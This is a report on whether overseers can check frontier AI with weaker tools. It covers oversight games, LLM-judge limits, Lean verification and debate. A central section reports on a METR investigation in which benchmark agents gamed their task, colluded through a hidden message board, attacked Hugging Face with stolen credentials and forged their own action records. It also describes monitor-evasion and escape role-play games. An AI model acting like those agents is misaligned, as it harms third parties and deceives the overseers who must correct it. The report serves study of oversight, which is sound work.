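The banks also do not seem to have used Mythos in ways that would have disadvantaged their supervisors. Axios found that organisations with access were mostly searching their own networks for flaws. There is no sign that any bank used the model to draft its reports to the Fed or to disguise losses. For ordinary supervisory work, such as reading loan files, the Fed could in principle have rented other closed models. From July these presumably included Fable 5, which CNBC describes as a version of Mythos that Anthropic released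 more broadly.

The Fed would still have needed Mythos for some supervisory judgements. Suppose a bank tells its examiner that it ran Mythos on its systems, found 40 serious flaws and fixed them all. The examiner can confirm the repairs from the bank's records but, without a comparable model, cannot easily find out whether a more thorough search would have found 400. The answer could affect how much capital the bank has to hold, since regulators require banks to hold some against cyberattacks and other operational risks. Bloomberg notes that these risks are harder to measure than market or credit risks. Daniel Newman, head of the research firm Futurum Group, argued more broadly to CNBC that the Fed should at least have had a chance to evaluate the technology.

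The accounts by CNBC, Bloomberg and Axios describe no decision that the Fed put off for lack of Mythos, got wrong, or made on a bank's word alone. This is only weak evidence that all went well. US bank examinations are confidential, so a mistake might never become public, and a flaw that everyone missed might not come to light until somebody exploited it. Still, three months is a short time in bank supervision, and many of the banks the Fed supervises presumably lacked Mythos at first too. The gap probably did more to leave the Fed's own systems exposed than to weaken its supervision.

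An open-weight model would not have filled the gap in time. According to Figueiredo, Andrew Strait of AISI estimated in June that open models were five to seven months behind the leading ones, which meant that a match for Mythos Preview would arrive between September and November. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI rated as comparable to Mythos 5, came out on 4 November. A supervisor checking last year's accounts can often wait seven months for a better tool, but a defender may not be able to, because an attacker could get the same capability first. The Fed would also have had to run a Chinese model on its own systems while it was asking banks whether they used Chinese technology.

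### How METR investigated 1,200 agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must attack a program through one specified flaw. This is impossible for perhaps 30 to 40% of the programs. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave each other messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. About 700 of them went on to attack the model-sharing site Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked.

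These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They agreed with OpenAI in advance on seven questions, including what the agents did, why, and whether they tried to hide it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

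The investigators' access improved over three visits. For the first, two-day visit, OpenAI selected about 285 transcripts (records of an agent's reasoning and actions) by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out the limits of this sample, and OpenAI invited the team back twice. By the third visit, OpenAI had supplied 1,196 transcripts found with a simple search for the message board's address, some of which overlapped with the first set. In all, METR had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning unedited and a copy of the message board. It also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

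The transcripts were too long for a human team to read in full. METR reports that they often ran to many millions of tokens each. If they averaged 5 million, the whole set came to about 5 billion words, which would take one person more than 150 years to read full-time. METR therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had released to the public. These agents, which often managed teams of other agents, picked out a small number of passages for people to inspect.

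Even a paying customer could not have done this with the ordinary service. OpenAI's filters against hacking at first interfered with the analysis, and OpenAI, the firm under investigation, turned them off for the investigators, which METR called crucial. OpenAI also raised the team's usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million.

### What the AI analysts got wrong

GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice of analyst because about 5% of the agents in the attack were running on the same model. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, and the AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR had a second AI analyst review the episode, and it suggested that the first might have been too harsh,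 since other agents on the message board had approved the plan.

Other mistakes were more ordinary. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR did not notice some of these errors for a while. It judged that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of them, but that without AI the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available.

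The AI analysts also missed some of what they were looking for. Some agents had learned to fake the record of their own actions, so that a transcript showed one command while the agent ran another. GPT-5.6 Sol found clear signs of this in 96 transcripts, or about 7%. METR then came across several cases the search had missed, including one involving the agent that had started the message board. The true figure is probably higher, and nobody knows what share of cases the search caught.

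METR could check parts of the work without trusting the model's judgement. It picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it, to test whether its records were complete. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant message-board activity, and captured a bit over 90% of the activity itself. It had to reconstruct the times of most actions, so it tested its method on about 139,000 actions whose times it already knew, and the typical error was 12 seconds. Claims about an agent's motives are much harder to test this way, and METR warned that its picture of the agents' reasoning might be too charitable.

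### What METR could not establish

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased OpenAI model, which METR could not question or experiment on. OpenAI said it had cut off its own researchers' access too. The agreement also excluded important questions: whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. METR could investigate events only up to 13 July, and agents went on to compromise OpenAI's own systems after that date. OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as METR's report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and METR did not see it beforehand.

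OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR stood by those conclusions, but acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this had influenced some drafting and editing decisions.

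In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one commenter argued that these terms gave OpenAI too much control for the report to count as independent. Another objected that the method would fail completely if AI models were really conspiring, because one of the models under suspicion had analysed the evidence. METR largely conceded the second point, saying that it had not caught GPT-5.6 Sol lying but was not confident that it would have noticed.

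A different model might have reduced that risk. A commenter asked whether METR could have used Anthropic's Claude or an open-weight model instead, which the report had not made clear. OpenAI would probably have been reluctant to send its agents' raw reasoning to a competitor. Running an open-weight model on OpenAI's premises would have avoided that problem, and the model would presumably have been less biased toward OpenAI's agents. But it would have been weaker than the model METR used, which was already making serious mistakes, and the team would have needed enough hardware to process billions of tokens in a few days.

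A stronger analyst would have answered few of the questions that METR had to leave open. Most were open because OpenAI had excluded them or had withheld the main model. METR's understanding of the attack also improved substantially between visits with the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but with more time, faster use of the model and about four times as many transcripts. OpenAI had better access than METR to both models and records, but Fortune reported that it did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face.

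## Can a weaker AI reliably check a stronger one?

In tests so far, a weaker model often catches a stronger one when the gap between them is small or the task favours the checker. Nobody has shown that this works reliably across a large gap. A stronger checker usually does better, but on some tasks it hardly helps, and on one kind of judgement most of the leading models of summer 2026 did about as well as random guessing.

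### Oversight as a game

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed measurements. It treats oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch misconduct, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. The researchers had fourteen language models play both roles and recorded how often each Guard beat each Houdini.

They turned the results into Elo scores, with one score for each model as a Guard and another as a Houdini. If the Guard's score is G and the Houdini's is H, then

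Guard's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A Guard with the same score as its opponent wins half of its games. A Guard 100 points behind wins 36%, and one 400 points behind wins 9%.

These scores measure skill at one game. A model that is 100 points behind in general ability is not necessarily 100 points behind at catching cheats. To link the two, Engels and colleagues compared each model's score in a game with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected a curve with two plateaus. Below a certain level of general ability, a model can't really play the game, so a little more ability makes no difference. Above a second level, it already plays as well as possible, so more ability adds nothing. Between the two levels, skill rises in a straight line:

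skill = E₁ + α(g − g₁)

Here g is the model's general ability, g₁ is the level at which more ability starts to raise skill, and E₁ is the skill of a model on the lower plateau. The slope α is the number of points of skill gained per extra point of ability.

The researchers first tried this on a counting game where players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The models wrote programs to play the game, and their scores mostly followed the predicted curve. Some of the weaker models fitted the curve less well, perhaps because people voting on Chatbot Arena reward a pleasing style as well as ability.

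If an open-weight model has already reached the upper plateau for a task, an overseer gains nothing by using a frontier model. If the open-weight model is still on the lower plateau, the overseer needs a much better model, because a slightly better one won't help.

### The four games and their results

In the party game Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) play against one Mafia member (the Houdini) without knowing who that is. Each night the Mafia member eliminates a villager, and each day the surviving players talk and vote out a suspect. The villagers win if they vote out the Mafia member in time.

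In Debate, two models (the Houdinis) argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds. A judge (the Guard), who can't see the source text, then picks a side.

Backdoor Code is the closest of the four to an audit. The Houdini adds a hidden fault to a working program. It wins only if the program still passes its ordinary tests, gives a wrong result on an input the Houdini chose, and gets past the Guard. The Guard inspects the code five times and goes with the majority verdict.

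Wargames is a role-play about a fictional AI company. Over five simulated months, one model tries to escape the company's control and another tries to stop it. A third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates events and decides whether the escape succeeded. Each pair of models played 50 times.

| Game | Guards, as general ability rises | Houdinis, as general ability rises | Guard's estimated success at a general gap of 400 points |
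|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Improve | Stay about the same | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Improve quickly | Improve more slowly | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Improve slightly | Improve quickly | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Improve | Stay about the same | 9.4% |

The 51.7% success rate in debate is barely better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. In the other games, a player who acts at random almost never wins, so the higher rate in debate doesn't mean it is the best case for a weak overseer.

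Otherwise, the differences come from the head start the rules give one side and how fast each side's skill grows with general ability. In Wargames, the Houdinis' skill hardly depended on how capable they were, so a weak Guard that loses to a strong Houdini would do about as badly against a weak one. For a task like that, the quality of the overseer's own tool matters much more than the quality of the firm's. In Backdoor Code, the Guards start ahead, but the Houdinis gain on them quickly as general ability grows, so the gap between the two models matters.

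Even in Backdoor Code, working faults written by stronger models were no harder for a Guard to spot. The stronger models were just better at producing faults that worked. This was in early 2025, and newer systems may be harder to watch. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported for Britain's AISI that many of the properties that let monitors catch AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

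### How much weight can the 400-point figures bear?

The figures in the last column of the table are extrapolated rather than measured in games. The models' ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1103 for Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, to 1377 for ChatGPT-4o. Engels and colleagues fitted straight lines to the results and extended them to a gap of 400, assuming no plateau along the way.

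In the games they did play, weak Guards did much better than 10% at Backdoor Code. Even the strongest Houdinis did not win significantly more than half their games against the weakest Guards. But the Guards' detection rate must be lower than their win rate. A Houdini that fails to produce a working fault loses automatically, so the Guards won some games in which there was nothing to find. The rules also don't penalise false alarms. A Guard that flagged every program would never lose, but a supervisor that accused every bank would soon lose its credibility.

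The 400-point figures also assume nested oversight rather than a single check. A weak trusted model checks a slightly stronger one. If that model passes, it becomes the Guard for the next, still stronger model, and so on up to the target. Every check has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances for each check. The figures use the number of steps that gives the best result.

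Splitting one check into several smaller ones does not always help. In a game that favours neither side, and where each point of general ability adds one point of skill, a checker 400 points weaker than the model it checks succeeds 9% of the time. Two checks across gaps of 200 points each succeed 24% of the time, so both succeed only 6% of the time. If the rules give the checker a 400-point head start, the single check succeeds 50% of the time, while the two smaller ones succeed 76% of the time each and 58% together. An overseer could check in steps by using a model it trusts to vet a stronger one before putting the stronger one to work, but it would gain little unless the vetting favoured the checker.

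A 400-point gap is also larger than the one most overseers face. It exceeds the gap between a model that runs on a laptop and one of the best models of early 2025. In the test of professional work that Mozilla reported, Fable 5 led the open-weight Kimi K3 by 92 points. That test's scale differs from Chatbot Arena's, so the comparison is rough, but an overseer running a good, recent open-weight model is probably closer to 100 points behind than 400. An overseer running an old model on a single graphics processor could be much further behind.

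Engels and colleagues concede several other weaknesses. They told the models to deceive, and a model that learned to deceive in training might behave differently. The hidden faults were often obvious to a human reader, while real attacks can be spread across many files. The models only played the part of an escaping AI, which is easier than escaping. In Debate, they assumed the debaters would oppose each other, although advanced models might collude against the judge. They also calculated the nested figures as if each check were independent, although one mistake could lead to another.

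### Why CAISI's scores don't fit the formula

CAISI's ratings look much like Elo scores, because 400 points mean roughly a tenfold difference in odds on both scales. If the ratings could be used in the formula, GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro in May would give V4 Pro about a 7% chance of catching GPT-5.5 doing something it shouldn't.

That calculation would be wrong, because Elo scores come from contests between players, while CAISI's scores come from models' attempts at fixed tasks. The 460-point gap measures how much better GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are than V4 Pro's, not how well V4 Pro can inspect GPT-5.5's work.

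Suppose a bank uses GPT-5.5 to prepare a report, and V4 Pro checks this kind of report correctly 90% of the time. V4 Pro's accuracy is still 90% even if GPT-5.5 would check it correctly 99% of the time. The gap between the models matters only if GPT-5.5's greater ability makes its report harder to check than a weaker model's.

Converting CAISI's scores into a chance of detection requires knowing how much harder checking becomes as the overseen model improves. The Houdini curves measure this for the four games, and the increase in difficulty ranges from almost none in Debate to a great deal in Backdoor Code. Nobody seems to have measured it for loan files or safety reports.

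### How much expert work can an AI judge save?

An overseer may also want to measure how often a system goes wrong, such as what share of a bank's AI-written letters mislead customers. Experts can verify a few hundred letters, while a model can mark a hundred thousand. But *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that letting a model do most of the marking saves much less expert work than one might hope when that model is no better than the system it marks.

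Simply trusting a weaker judge's marks can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose the judge gets 80 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right. Model A gets those 80 and 5 more right, and model B gets those 80 and 10 more right, so B is better by 90 to 85. But if the judge's answers serve as the answer key, A scores 95 and B scores 90, because a model loses a mark whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. Dorner and colleagues proved that this kind of judge reverses the whole ranking whenever every model being ranked gets right all the questions the judge gets right. The effect was milder with real models and multiple-choice questions. As the judge, Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on a broad exam called MMLU, scrambled the order of the ten best models without fully reversing it.

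Even if a judge agrees with experts 95% of the time, its estimate of a model's score could be off by up to 5 percentage points in either direction, so it can only be relied on to rank models whose scores are more than 10 points apart.

The standard remedy is to have experts verify a small random sample. The average difference between their marks and the judge's is an estimate of the judge's bias, and the overseer can subtract it from the judge's average on the large sample. The result is right on average, but it may still be imprecise. Dorner and colleagues showed that the best possible correction of this kind reduces the number of verified answers needed by a factor of at most

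1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the truth. They then proved that if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right, ρ² cannot exceed one half. The factor is therefore at most 2. An auditor who would need 1,000 verified answers without a judge still needs at least 500 with one, even if the judge marks a million answers for free.

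For example, suppose a system gets 900 out of 1,000 answers right, and a judge also makes 100 mistakes per 1,000. In the best case, the judge catches all 100 of the system's errors, and all its own mistakes are false alarms. It then flags 200 answers, half of them wrongly. Here ρ² is 0.44, so the auditor needs 556 verified answers instead of 1,000. If the judge's mistakes are split evenly between missed errors and false alarms, the auditor needs about 800. As the evaluated system improves and makes fewer errors, a judge with a similar error rate raises about as many false alarms as correct flags.

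The same judge might still be very good at finding errors. In the best case, all 100 mistakes are among the 200 answers it flags, and a person can find them without reading the other 800. The overseer can't know whether this is so, however, without verifying some of the answers the judge passed. The theorem limits how precisely an overseer can estimate an error rate, but many investigations don't need an estimate, because one proven violation is enough.

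### What the theorem assumes

The proof covers right-or-wrong scores, unbiased estimates and random samples. It also compares how often the judge is right with how often the evaluated model is right, which makes sense only if judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. A weak judge can save far more where checking is much easier than doing, as when a firm has put its evidence into an easily checked form. Dorner and colleagues make a similar exception for tasks with plenty of data for training a specialised judge.

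A better judge raises the limit in proportion. If it makes half as many mistakes as the system it marks, the maximum saving is a factor of 4 instead of 2. In practice, though, better judges still saved little. On MMLU, the factor stayed below 2 except when leading models marked the far weaker Llama 2 7B. It stayed below 2 even when GPT-4 marked Llama 3 70B, the weaker model. In a further test, Llama 3.1 405B gave a probability instead of a plain verdict, and the factor slightly exceeded 2 for a model about 5% less accurate than the judge.

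An overseer with a frontier model would still need experts to check answers. Renting one might somewhat reduce the number of verified answers it needs, but an agency with 20 experts and a modest model may be better off than one with 5 experts and the best model on the market. The theorem applies to people too. If an agency replaces its experts with cheaper reviewers who are less accurate than the system they check, it runs into the same limit.

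### Cheap, corrected and specialised judges

Later work has tried to get better estimates from imperfect judges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) criticises the common practice of treating a judge's marks as the truth or correcting them with rules of thumb. Instead, it includes the judge's true and false positive rates in the estimate. These rates can differ between groups of cases, which would suit a supervisor whose tool is good at reading mortgages but poor at reading derivatives.

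*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) compared a cheap judge with a frontier one. The judges compared items in pairs to pick out the best few from a longer list. Recall, the share of the true best items that a judge finds, corresponds to the detection rate in oversight. For most levels of recall, correcting the cheap judge's biases cost less than using the frontier judge. But the frontier judge reached perfect recall for about 42 cents, and the last few points of recall were worth the extra money. The exact price advantage will change with suppliers' prices.

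If this carries over to supervision, a corrected cheap model would be a sensible first filter for a tax authority that only needs to find most of the suspicious returns, but a poor choice for an overseer that must catch every case. A cost difference of 42 cents would rarely decide the choice, so an overseer's reasons for avoiding the frontier model would be about independence.

An overseer can also train a small model for one kind of judging. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes such judges as often preferable to a well-prompted frontier model, since they perform better at a smaller size and are less prone to common biases. This is encouraging for agencies with years of decided cases to train on. But as the paper's title suggests, it is uncertain how long such a judge stays useful. Last year's filings contain only the mistakes that people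 and models made that year, so an agency that rarely retrains its judge would fall behind, just as it would if it kept using an old open-weight model.

### People who check AI with AI

In most agencies a person makes the final decision. Experiments give only limited evidence that this makes up for some of the tool's weaknesses.

Early work often used weak language models in place of human judges. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested such judges on several methods for getting the truth from a stronger model. According to *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), it was hard to do reliably better than simply letting the strong model choose an answer and defend it. In another 2024 experiment, Khan and colleagues had a single model argue for an answer that might be right or wrong. Judges agreed more often with stronger models and so made more mistakes. The models in both experiments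 are long out of date, but an overseer that hears only the firm's account faces the same risk.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies with human judges. In the first, 192 people answered hard two-choice questions with the help of a version of GPT-4 that got 75% of them right. Participants knew the model was usually but not always right. Half of them read its arguments for both answers before having an open conversation with it, and the other half went straight to the conversation.

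Someone who accepted every answer in this study would have scored 75% and caught none of the model's mistakes, so overall accuracy is a poor test of an overseer. Reading arguments for both sides gave no overall advantage, but it improved accuracy on questions the model had got wrong and presumably lowered it on the others. An overseer might well accept that trade-off, since a missed violation often matters more than an unnecessary follow-up question.

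In the second study, people read long answers from GPT-4 and then researched them online. One group also had the model's guidance on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A bank examiner who reads a fluent AI-written report and then looks for supporting documents could make the same mistake, and a better search tool might only find more documents that seem to support the report.

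Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a more hopeful result from 2022, when Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model answered difficult questions better than either did alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the model had helped, but the new analysis found that, on factual questions, people who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. Much of the benefit could have come from people answering for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's, which works only as long as people know things that the model doesn't.

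The participants in these studies were mostly not experts, and the model dates from 2023, so a trained supervisor with a current tool might do better or worse. Supervisors have one lasting advantage over these participants because they hold confidential information, such as what three other banks have reported about the same borrower, which a firm's model can't learn from public data however capable it becomes. But Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments on people working with AI and found that when the AI was better than the person, the pair usually did worse than the AI alone. An examiner who overrules a strong model may often be wrong, and it is hard to tell when.

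### Are stronger models better judges?

In most of the games that Engels and colleagues studied, more capable models were better Guards. This pattern does not hold for some judgements that have no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell good AI safety research proposals from worse ones. The test has 92 pairs of proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, and a model scores a point when it prefers the one that an experienced researcher preferred.

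Reliable labels were hard to get. Ten researchers first rated the proposals independently, and two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test includes only pairs of proposals for which a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion and scored one proposal at least two points out of five higher than the other. Other researchers agreed with the label in these clearer cases an estimated 77% of the time.

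The models scored between about 41% and 60%. Only Fable 5, which scored highest, did better than chance by a statistically significant margin, and only narrowly. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that METR used to read OpenAI's transcripts, scored close to chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the models' ranking means little. But it is surprising that so many did so badly on pairs that researchers found relatively easy.

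The open-weight Kimi K3 did at least as well as most of the closed models. Given the researchers' scoring guide, it scored 59% in one comparison, against 60% for Fable 5 and 51% for Opus 5. When the models also saw examples of the researchers' past preferences, Kimi K3 rose to 66%, while Fable 5 slipped to 59% and Opus 5 fell to 41%. Those differences are partly noise too, but the results give an overseer no reason to assume that the most expensive model has the best judgement.

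Some of the failures look correctable. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though the scoring guide warned against this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the affected pairs, of which there were only 18. Fable 5 reached 69% accuracy on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. Before relying on a tool for new cases, an agency could look for faults like these by running it on old cases with known outcomes, in both orders and with different instructions.

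*TASTE* measures agreement with ten people from one field, so a model with unusual but sound opinions would score badly. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* objected that the test was unfair to both sides because the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and the models used few tokens and could not search the web. Fable 5 improved with more effort, from 48% at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest. None of the other models that Baig and colleagues tested this way improved consistently, so more computing time alone would probably not have closed the gap with the researchers.

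## When is checking easy enough for a weak tool?

A weak tool is good enough, even when the firm's own AI is far more capable, if the firm backs its claim with evidence that the tool can check piece by piece. The clearest examples come from mathematics, where a simple program can now confirm proofs of theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. But much of what overseers want to know doesn't come with such evidence, and it is especially hard to check whether a firm has left something out.

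### How a simple program can check a difficult proof

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI models write proofs that a computer can check. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the computer checks proofs down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In theory, a person could do this by hand, but there are far too many steps.

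Lean uses a small program called the kernel to accept or reject proofs. The kernel receives a proof as a huge number of tiny steps and checks that each one follows from what came before under a short, fixed list of rules. For example, a proof that already contains "A" and "if A, then B" may go on to "B". The kernel accepts this step if the symbols match. If any step fails, it rejects the whole proof.

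Checking a step doesn't require understanding why the author chose it, so the checker can be far less capable than the author. The check also works if the author is untrustworthy, because a false step fails no matter who wrote it.

The kernel itself has to be correct. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, an error that could let it accept a false statement. But an overseer can inspect a proof checker's verdict more thoroughly than anyone can inspect a language model's, because people can read a small kernel line by line and the overseer can run the same proof through a second checker written by someone else.

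In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge had proposed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves can focus very sharply but only briefly, so focusing is much milder at a typical moment than at the worst one. According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day. OpenAI announced the result on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, where it described the manuscripts as "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

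Mathematicians could therefore know that the theorem was true before they understood why. So could anyone else with Lean and a suitable computer, even if they had no AI model. OpenAI had already used Lean to check the mathematics and computer science in the same release, but experts, including a Nobel laureate, were still reviewing the physics result.

Proofs in ordinary prose are much harder to check. In February, OpenAI (2026) published its attempts at First Proof, a set of research problems in mathematics, and acknowledged that the attempts were hard to verify without expert review. Even with expert feedback, it could say only that at least five had a high chance of being right.

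A formal proof can be expensive to write, but the author bears most of that cost. A commenter on the blog post *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) put the computing cost of one of OpenAI's Lean proofs at $1 million or $2 million. The proof concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

### What a person still has to read

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to judge whether that statement matches what everyone meant. Suppose a bank proves that its trading program never exceeds a risk limit. If the formal definition of "exceeds" covers only end-of-day positions, Lean will accept the proof even if the program breaks the limit every afternoon.

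Reading the statement is still much less work than reading the proof. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results that one of its models had both found and put into Lean. The publication ran to 249 pages and gave a Lean proof for each of its ten results, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). A reader who only wants to know whether the results are true can check their formal statements instead of all 249 pages, but also has to check any new definitions the statements use, since these can contain mistakes.

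AI-written Lean code needs extra tests. An author can cover a gap in a proof with the placeholder "sorry", or assume the missing fact as an extra axiom. A program can search for both. But Xena noted in November that nobody had yet systematically run the necessary tests on OpenAI's October release of 722 papers, about 45% of which came with Lean code. A sign error had already led to the retraction of three papers without Lean code.

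A Lean proof also covers only its own statement. In December OpenAI posted six papers on spaces that have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that Lean accepted one such example, which is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers also argue that infinitely many exist, which is a separate claim. When a firm describes a whole report as verified, an overseer should likewise check which of its claims the verification covers.

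*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found that OpenAI's Lean proof about fluid flow did not match the argument in its prose. The paper also proved that no program can translate ambiguous mathematical prose into Lean faithfully in every case. The mismatch doesn't undermine the theorem if the formal statement is right. But a mismatch would matter to an overseer relying on a firm's explanation of why a system is safe, because Lean might have accepted a different argument from the one in the explanation.

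### Testing a stronger prover with random questions

Few claims in oversight come with a formal proof. In the 1980s, computer scientists developed another way to check claims, the interactive proof, in which a limited checker asks a much more powerful prover random questions.

Suppose a colour-blind inspector holds two balls that look identical to her, and a firm claims that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks the firm whether she swapped them. The firm can always answer correctly if the balls differ in colour, but otherwise it can only guess, and it will be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024, and for twenty times it is about 1 in a million. If the firm gets all twenty right, the inspector can be almost certain that the balls differ, even though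 she can't see the difference herself.

A bank supervisor could use the same idea to test a bank's claim that its model detects forged documents. The supervisor would mix its own forgeries with genuine documents and check whether the model picked them out. It could do this without being good at spotting forgeries, because it would know which documents it had planted. It would have to keep the list of planted documents secret, which could be difficult if it prepared the test on a tool whose data the bank's supplier could see.

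This kind of test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. If a developer claims that its model can't help anyone build a weapon, wrong answers prove little, because the model might be giving them on purpose.

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on other researchers' work, proved that a checker with little time can use an interactive proof to verify the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the solving took. One such problem is working out who wins certain board games with perfect play. But the method needs an exact mathematical question, and nobody knows how to turn "this bank has set aside enough for bad loans" into one.

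### Is finding really harder than checking?

Suppose an investigator has a list of 60 transfers and wants to know whether some of them add up to exactly £1 million. There are more than a billion billion possible combinations (2^60). Some methods avoid trying them all, but nobody knows one that stays fast as the list grows. If someone proposes a combination, though, the investigator only has to add it up.

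In computer science, NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes", and P is the class of yes-or-no problems that it can quickly solve. "Quickly" means the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The general advantage of checking over finding depends on P being different from NP, which most experts believe but nobody has proved.

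Recent results are a reason for some caution. Hundreds of papers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which one central NP problem takes exponential time to solve. In October 2026 OpenAI's system proved the hypothesis false, and 杨 reports that the result was also checked with Lean. Finding a solution to this problem is therefore easier than people thought, though P and NP may still differ.

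If P turned out to equal NP, overseers could still check answers. Finding answers would also become easier for everyone, including overseers, if the new methods were fast enough to use. A more immediate difficulty for overseers is that a negative claim may have no short proof. A firm can show that seven transfers add up to £1 million by listing them, but if it claims that no combination does, nobody knows a short way to prove it in general. Many claims in oversight are negative, such as that a report omits nothing important or that a model has no hidden behaviour.

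### Can debate make ordinary claims checkable?

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI models argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. They hoped the debaters would narrow their disagreement to something the judge could check.

Suppose two models disagree about the total value of 10,000 loans. The judge asks each model for the subtotal of each half of the list. Since their totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half, so the judge divides that half again. After at most 14 rounds, only one loan is left, and the judge checks its file. In theory, if both models debate perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle far more questions this way than by reading one model's written proof.

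Ordinary arguments often don't divide so neatly. A dishonest debater can build a long argument with a mistake that neither side can locate, so the honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to show the judge a faulty step. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in 2020, and researchers have since proposed rules that avoid it under certain assumptions. The final step can also be a matter of opinion. The judge may open the loan file and find that the dispute is about what a half-empty office building is worth. Engels and colleagues estimated from their experiments that a much weaker judge would do barely better than guessing.

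Another approach is to train a strong model to write solutions that a weaker one can check. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They trained a small model to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. They then rewarded a larger "helpful" model for correct solutions that the small model accepted, and a "sneaky" model for wrong solutions that the small model accepted.

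As training went on, people working under time pressure got better at checking the helpful model's solutions but worse at checking the sneaky model's. An overseer can't be sure which kind of model it is dealing with. The training also relied on known correct answers, which exist for school mathematics but not for most questions about risk. And firms would have to agree to use such models, unless the law required them to supply checkable evidence.

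### Which oversight tasks suit a weak tool?

The table lists five common tasks, from the easiest to check to the hardest.

| Task | How an overseer can check | Is a weak tool enough? | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in a filing | Recalculate it | Yes, a spreadsheet will do | Whether the inputs are true |
| Reproducing a model's output | Run the same model on the same input | Yes, with access to the exact model | Whether the output was right |
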